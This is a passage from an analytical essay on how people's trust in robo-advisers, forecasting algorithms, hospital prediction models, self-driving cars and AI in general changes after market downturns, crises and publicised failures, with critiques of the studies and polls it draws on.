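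In the model, clients can also leave for a third reason, that they expect too little of the algorithm. Greig and colleagues think this matters less than uncertainty and discomfort. Long-standing clients have had time to learn what the algorithm can do, and they did react less to falling markets. But those with a high-retention adviser were still about 21% less likely to leave in ordinary months, which suggests that some discomfort remains even after clients have learned what the algorithm can do.

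The study lacked a comparison group whose investments were managed by a person. Clients of a human fund manager might also leave after a bad month if nobody reassures them, in which case the effect would have little to do with algorithms. The downturns were ordinary falling months, far milder than March 2020, and about 14 extra clients in 10,000 left.

The clients also seem to be reacting to the wrong signal. In the model, they learn from how the algorithm performs compared with their alternatives. The table, however, divides months by whether the whole market fell, which is very weak evidence about the algorithm because almost any portfolio of shares would have fallen too. A client who leaves for that reason is blaming the algorithm for a market-wide fall. The human adviser's reassurance was useful here because the algorithm was sound, but the same skill would also keep clients in a bad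 one.

Other investors also relied less on automated advice when prices fell. TSE's *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025) describes a study by Milo Bianchi and Marie Brière of about 38,000 French savers. Some used a robo-adviser that sent alerts but left the decision to them. Users who adjusted their investments usually followed its suggestions, and they earned higher returns than non-users. But they became much less likely to act on the alerts when share prices were falling, which is when sticking to a plan matters most.

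People rely on a program more steadily if it acts unless they stop it. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) reports a ten-week investment experiment that tested this. By the final round, about 38% of participants without a robo-adviser had moved all their money into cash, compared with 25% of those who received only advice and 0.4% of those whose program carried out its recommendations by default. Staying with the program was the right choice because its recommendations were optimal by construction. If a distribution shift caused the program to stop working, the same default would keep people relying on it just as steadily.

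### One bad forecast or a lasting change

Kim and Park (2024), in *Trust Dynamics in Financial Decision Making*, tested how people respond when the pattern behind the forecasts breaks. In each of 30 rounds, 157 online participants predicted a share price, saw an adviser's forecast, and then gave a final prediction. Halfway through, the price jumped. For some participants it went straight back to its earlier pattern, and for others it stayed at the new level. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told it came from an AI and others from a human expert.

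Participants gave the advice about as much weight after the single jump as before, but they gave it less after the lasting change. On the scale from 0 to 1, the weight then fell by 0.065 for the AI's advice (p = 0.06) and by 0.151 for the human expert's.

Kim and Park conclude that the human expert lost significantly more trust than the AI, but their test doesn't quite support this. The regression they describe has no term for a general change after the break, so the 0.151 they report as the difference between the two advisers is only the human expert's decline. Subtracting the AI's decline of 0.065 leaves a difference of 0.086. If the two declines are about equally precise, that difference would fall slightly short of the usual threshold for significance. The safer reading is that people relied less on both advisers and that the AI's decline was no larger than the human expert's.

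Relying less on the machine may well have been sensible. Suppose a forecasting rule closes 30% of the gap between its last forecast and the actual price each round. After a lasting jump of 10, its errors would be about 10, 7, 4.9 and 3.4, and a participant who noticed that the price had moved would beat it for several rounds. After a jump that lasted only one round, she would do better to ignore it, but the two kinds of jump look the same in the round when they happen.

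Kim and Park also cite Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), who propose that people might reject algorithms in uncertain fields because they have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that the step from a perfect forecast to a slightly wrong one feels larger than the same step between two bad forecasts. For example, if an algorithm is always off by 10, and a person is exactly right half the time and off by 24 the other half, the algorithm has the smaller average error, 10 against 12. But if an error feels as bad as its square root, the average discomfort is about 3.2 for the algorithm and 2.4 for the person, so people would choose the person.

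This could matter after a shock, when even a good algorithm rarely gets close to the right answer but a human whose guesses vary more sometimes does. Kim and Park's experiment can't test this idea because both advisers gave the same forecasts, so they were equally likely to be nearly perfect.

### What users can see in time

Participants in that experiment learned how wrong the advice had been after every round. In a crisis, feedback is usually slower and much less complete. A pharmacy customer who uses the terminal five times has a 66% chance of getting no wrong answers if its error rate is 8%, and a 47% chance if the rate is 14%. She can therefore learn almost nothing from five good answers about whether the terminal has got worse, even if she would recognise a wrong answer.

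Hospital staff see many more cases, but they notice false alerts more easily than missed patients, because a false alert interrupts a nurse and a missed patient triggers no alert. This is one reason to expect hospitals to notice sooner when a program starts giving too many false alerts than when it starts missing patients.

The number of alerts is also available long before anyone knows how many were right. In the 24 hospitals, 9% or 10% of patients set off an alert each week before the first COVID-19 case. The share was 11% in the first week after that case, 15% in the second and 21% in the third. A hospital that tracked this figure would have had a clear warning by the third week. But the warning would show only that conditions had changed, as they had for the Taiwanese robo-adviser, whose users were right to keep using it.

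Checking whether a model still works requires waiting for outcomes, and checking too early can distort the result. Wynants and colleagues found that researchers built many models without patients whose outcomes weren't yet known. Suppose that of 100 patients, 10 have died, 30 have gone home and 60 are still in hospital. Leaving out the 60 gives a death rate of 25%. If 6 of them later die, the true rate is 16%, and a model built on the early figures would overestimate the risk of death.

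Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals consider running a model silently at first, so that staff can compare its predictions with what happens before anyone acts on them. They also advise doctors to watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgement. These sensible precautions work less well in the first weeks of a new disease, because a silent trial delays any benefit and the doctors' judgement is based on other illnesses. If developers wait for enough outcomes and then retrain the model, the treatments and the mix of patients may have changed again by the time they finish.

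## When the shock is the machine's own failure

In an epidemic, pharmacy customers learn that standing in the queue is dangerous, but they learn nothing about the terminal. If the local newspaper instead reports that the terminal approved a combination of medicines that killed someone, customers have evidence about the terminal and would be wrong to ignore it.

A fatal mistake may be weak evidence of how often the terminal is wrong, though. If a customer knows that it has answered 10,000 queries and got 800 of them wrong, one more mistake raises its error rate from 8% to 8.01%. But someone who has only read about the death in the newspaper doesn't know about the 9,200 right answers. The death may also show the customer that more is at stake than she thought.

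### What one crash should change

In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*, this was apparently the first pedestrian death involving a driverless car, although a human driver was in it.

Fatal crashes are much rarer than wrong answers from the terminal. Human drivers go close to 100 million miles between them, according to Techyes (2023), so a fleet can drive for millions of miles without showing much about whether it is safer than people. One simple way to update an estimate is to treat a person's earlier belief as if it were driving she had already seen:

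estimated rate = (imagined crashes + real crashes) / (imagined miles + real miles)

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the test cars had driven 10 million miles without killing anyone. An unsure person expects them to do about as well as human drivers, and gives that belief the weight of one fatal crash in 100 million miles. A confident person expects the same but gives it ten times the weight. These are their estimates of fatal crashes per 100 million miles:

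| | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure person, 10 million real miles | 0.91 | 1.82 |
| Confident person, 10 million real miles | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Unsure person, 1 billion real miles with five earlier fatal crashes | 0.55 | 0.64 |

One crash among millions of miles should lead the unsure person to double her estimate. The earlier ten million miles without a death were very weak evidence of safety, since human drivers would usually manage that too. The same crash matters much less to the confident person, or to anyone judging a fleet with a long record.

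Even the doubled estimate is a tiny risk for a single ride. Over 10 miles, the unsure person's estimate of the chance of a fatal crash rises from about 0.9 in 10 million to 1.8 in 10 million. This gives her a reason to prefer a human driver, whose risk is 1 in 10 million, but hardly any reason to change her answer about whether she would be afraid to get in.

### Fear after the crashes of 2016 and 2018

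AAA, an American motoring organisation, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share who said yes rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death. The rise was largest among millennials, from 49% to 64%.

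Poll respondents don't estimate a crash rate, so we can't compare ten points directly with a doubling. But ten points is more than a quarter of the 37% of drivers who had not said they were afraid. A shift that large would be reasonable if many of them were unsure and already close to changing their minds, but hard to justify if they had held firm views based on a long record, which did not exist in 2018.

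The crash may not explain the entire rise. The share of drivers who were afraid had fallen 15 points during 2017, from 78% early in the year, with no comparable good news. It rose 10 points after the crash, so it was still lower in April 2018 than in early 2017. If the December figure happened to be unusually low, part of the rise was just a return to normal.

An earlier death produced much less change. A driver died in a Tesla while using its driver-assistance system in May 2016, and the news came out on 30 June. Fortune reports that in a survey of more than 1,500 Americans by the consulting firm AlixPartners, interest in self-driving cars was about three points lower than six weeks before, a difference that could easily be chance with samples of this size. Awareness of the technology rose by about ten points, so some people first learned of it through the crash and had no earlier trust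 to lose. Boston Consulting Group found no significant change from the previous year. AAA's figure of 78% in early 2017 was also the same as a year earlier, according to Fortune (2017).

The strongest reaction appears in tweets. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after Herzberg's death and a fatal Tesla crash in the same month. The share of negative tweets about self-driving technology rose from 14% to 46%. For tweets about Uber, which also runs an ordinary taxi service, it rose only from 19% to 30%.

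The change in tweet sentiment after the crashes is poor evidence of how far opinion moved. Sentiment software would probably classify "self-driving car kills pedestrian" as negative even if the person who posted it was only passing on the news. The people who tweeted about self-driving cars after the crashes may not have been the same people who did so before. And two weeks is too short to show whether anyone stayed worried.

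### Did opinion recover?

AAA's next survey found 71% afraid, according to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, so most of the rise was still there. After that the series is harder to follow, because AAA changed its method and warns that figures from before 2021 are not comparable with later ones:

| | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
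| Next survey | 71% |
| 2021 (new method) | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | about 60% |

The figures for 2021 to 2024 come from Teslarati. The new method could account for the entire drop from 71% to 54%, so the drop may not reflect recovery from the crash.

The 13-point rise in fear between 2022 and January 2023 was larger than the one after Herzberg's death, and it followed no single crash as well known. In Puma's release *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise*, AAA's director of automotive research said the organisation had not expected the increase. He suggested that well-publicised crashes caused by over-reliance on driver assistance might explain it. That is possible, but if fear can rise by 13 points without an obvious cause, the rise of several points in spring 2018 could have happened without Herzberg's death.

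Like the surveys from before and during the pandemic, these polls have no comparison group. The nearest substitute is a similar technology not involved in the crash. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) allows such a comparison over a longer period. Between 2019 and 2025, drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned self-driving cars, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. A general turn against automation therefore can't explain the decline. News of crashes might, but people also began to encounter driverless cars on their own streets in those years.

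Other surveys show mixed trends. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% in 2018 to 19% in October 2025, according to James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports a confidence index of 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Over that time, more people came to understand what full automation meant, but people were hardly more willing to use it.

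There are also signs that attitudes have improved since 2023. AAA found that 13% of drivers would trust a self-driving car in 2025, up from 9% a year before (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). In a May 2026 YouGov poll, 28% of Americans expected driverless cars to improve road safety and 32% expected them to harm it, compared with 19% and 39% in an earlier YouGov poll (both published as *Driverless Cars*).

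Comparing figures from different pollsters is risky. Gallup found in October 2025 that 10% of Americans had ridden in a driverless car. Four months later, Pew Research Center found that 5% had (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). The share of people who have ever done something can't halve in four months, so the difference must come from the samples or from how people understood the questions. Similar-sized differences between polls on fear or comfort could have the same cause.

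### Opinion against the safety record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports over 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, a much longer record than any test fleet had in 2018. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The record is also weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 2.7 over that distance, with a 7% chance of none.

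Even so, an average passenger in those cities would probably be safer in a Waymo car than with an average human driver. Only 7% of Americans in YouGov's 2026 poll thought a driverless car was safer to ride in, while 65% chose a car with a human driver. Respondents may have been thinking of other companies' cars, or of a snowy road far from any Waymo service. But if someone in Phoenix refuses a Waymo ride purely because she thinks a typical human driver is safer, she is probably relying on the machine too little.

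The same public may be relying too much on less capable systems. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision. Nearly one driver in ten believed they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep. Someone could therefore fear a robotaxi with a good record and still stop watching the road in her own car, which needs her supervision.

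### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed this effect in the laboratory and introduced the term "algorithm aversion". In five experiments on forecasting outcomes such as the success of business students, participants saw how well a statistical model had done, how well a human had done, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and his colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

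This is better evidence than the polls because the researchers knew the model was more accurate and randomly assigned which participants saw its mistakes. If participants had expected nearly perfect forecasts, the model's ordinary errors gave them some reason to think less of it, but they were wrong to bet on a forecaster who made bigger errors.

Participants in the experiments saw a fair sample of the model's forecasts, both good and bad, whereas newspaper readers in 2018 read about one of the worst failures of a self-driving car up to that time. If people stop using a good model even after seeing a fair sample, they might react more strongly to an unrepresentative disaster, but the experiments didn't test that.

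Later work has narrowed the finding. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Their participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, so the two results are compatible if people start with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it after seeing them fail. It is less certain that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans. In Kim and Park's share-price experiment, the AI lost no more influence than the human expert. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator regained their trust within minutes of the car's last failure.

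People also rely more on systems they can control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were considerably more likely to use a model's forecasts if they could adjust them, even if only very slightly. A driver using lane-keeping assistance can take the wheel, but a robotaxi passenger can't make even small corrections. That may be one reason drivers in the AAA Foundation's surveys increasingly preferred cars that assist them to cars that drive themselves.

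Many patients also seem to want human review. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. For tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI and 30% were comfortable, but people were generally more open to AI if a human reviewed its work. Human review is only a safeguard if the reviewer catches errors. If the reviewer approves whatever the AI suggests, patients may feel reassured and rely on the AI more than they should.

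### When one system's failure counts against the others

Herzberg's death involved Uber's software, but AAA asked drivers about self-driving cars in general. Those who became more afraid were judging every company's cars by one company's failure.

*The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes earlier work which found that people generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one human's failure to other humans. It also reports two new experiments on immoral behaviour. In the first, a chatbot's misconduct lowered people's moral opinion of chatbots in general, and a human assistant's misconduct did much the same for human assistants. In the second, the wrongdoer had a name and was described simply as "an AI" or "a human", and only the AI's misconduct lowered people's opinion of its group. The paper suggests that people see AIs as more alike than they see humans. However, these were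 moral judgements, and someone who thinks badly of AIs may still rely on one to check a bill.

People are sometimes right to generalise more from a machine's failure than from a person's. If a software fault makes one robotaxi miss a pedestrian at night, every car running the same software has that fault, whereas a taxi driver with poor eyesight may have colleagues who see well. Two chatbots with different names may also run on the same model and so share its faults. It makes less sense to blame another company that wrote its own software and uses different sensors, although similar training methods could have given both systems the same weakness.

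To judge which other systems to distrust after a failure, customers would need to know which ones share software, and companies rarely advertise that. A frightened customer might avoid every product called AI and lose the use of the good ones along with the faulty one. Or she might switch from the company in the news to a competitor that uses the same model, and remain exposed to the same fault.

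Uber suspended its self-driving tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto after Herzberg's death, so use of the cars there fell to zero regardless of what passengers thought of them.

### More concern and more use

Opinion of AI as a whole has also become more negative in the United States. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives Pew Research Center's results on how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life:

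| | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023. If an incident frightened people in 2025 or 2026, any effect on concern was too small or too brief to show up in Pew's figures, which are a year apart.

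The question can also miss growing worry, because someone who was already more concerned than excited gives the same answer after becoming much more concerned. This could be why YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (September 2026) seems to conflict with Pew's flat trend. YouGov asked how serious AI's risks are, and 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said they were very serious. The gap is wide enough that party politics may affect people's concern as much as anything an AI system has done.

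Use grew enormously over the same years. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all, a total that may include people who use only the company's other products. Public concern in the United States, one of ChatGPT's main markets, hasn't stopped its growth. But most of these users live elsewhere, so the figures don't prove that worried Americans use ChatGPT more.

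Robotaxis show the same pattern within one country. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, while JD Power's index barely moved. The company was running more cars in more cities, and it didn't need to win over most people. In Pew's survey of February 2026, only 7% of adults said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, but that is more than 15 million people. Riding in one may then make people more comfortable. Four in ten past riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of people who had never ridden, though people who already felt comfortable were also more likely to try it.

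Countries with more trust in AI also tend to use it more. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) ranks India and Nigeria at the top for both trust in AI and intentional use at work, and Germany and the Czech Republic low on both. This is compatible with the American trend. A country's age structure and economy could affect both trust and use, and they change slowly, whereas a chatbot can improve greatly in a year.

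People can also be concerned about AI without doubting its answers. Park reports growing worry about job losses, and a translator may fear for her job because the software has become good. She can reasonably be more concerned than excited about AI and still use it every day. If a scandal about false translations made her more careful, she might give the software as much work as before but check more of it, and the number of weekly users would not change.
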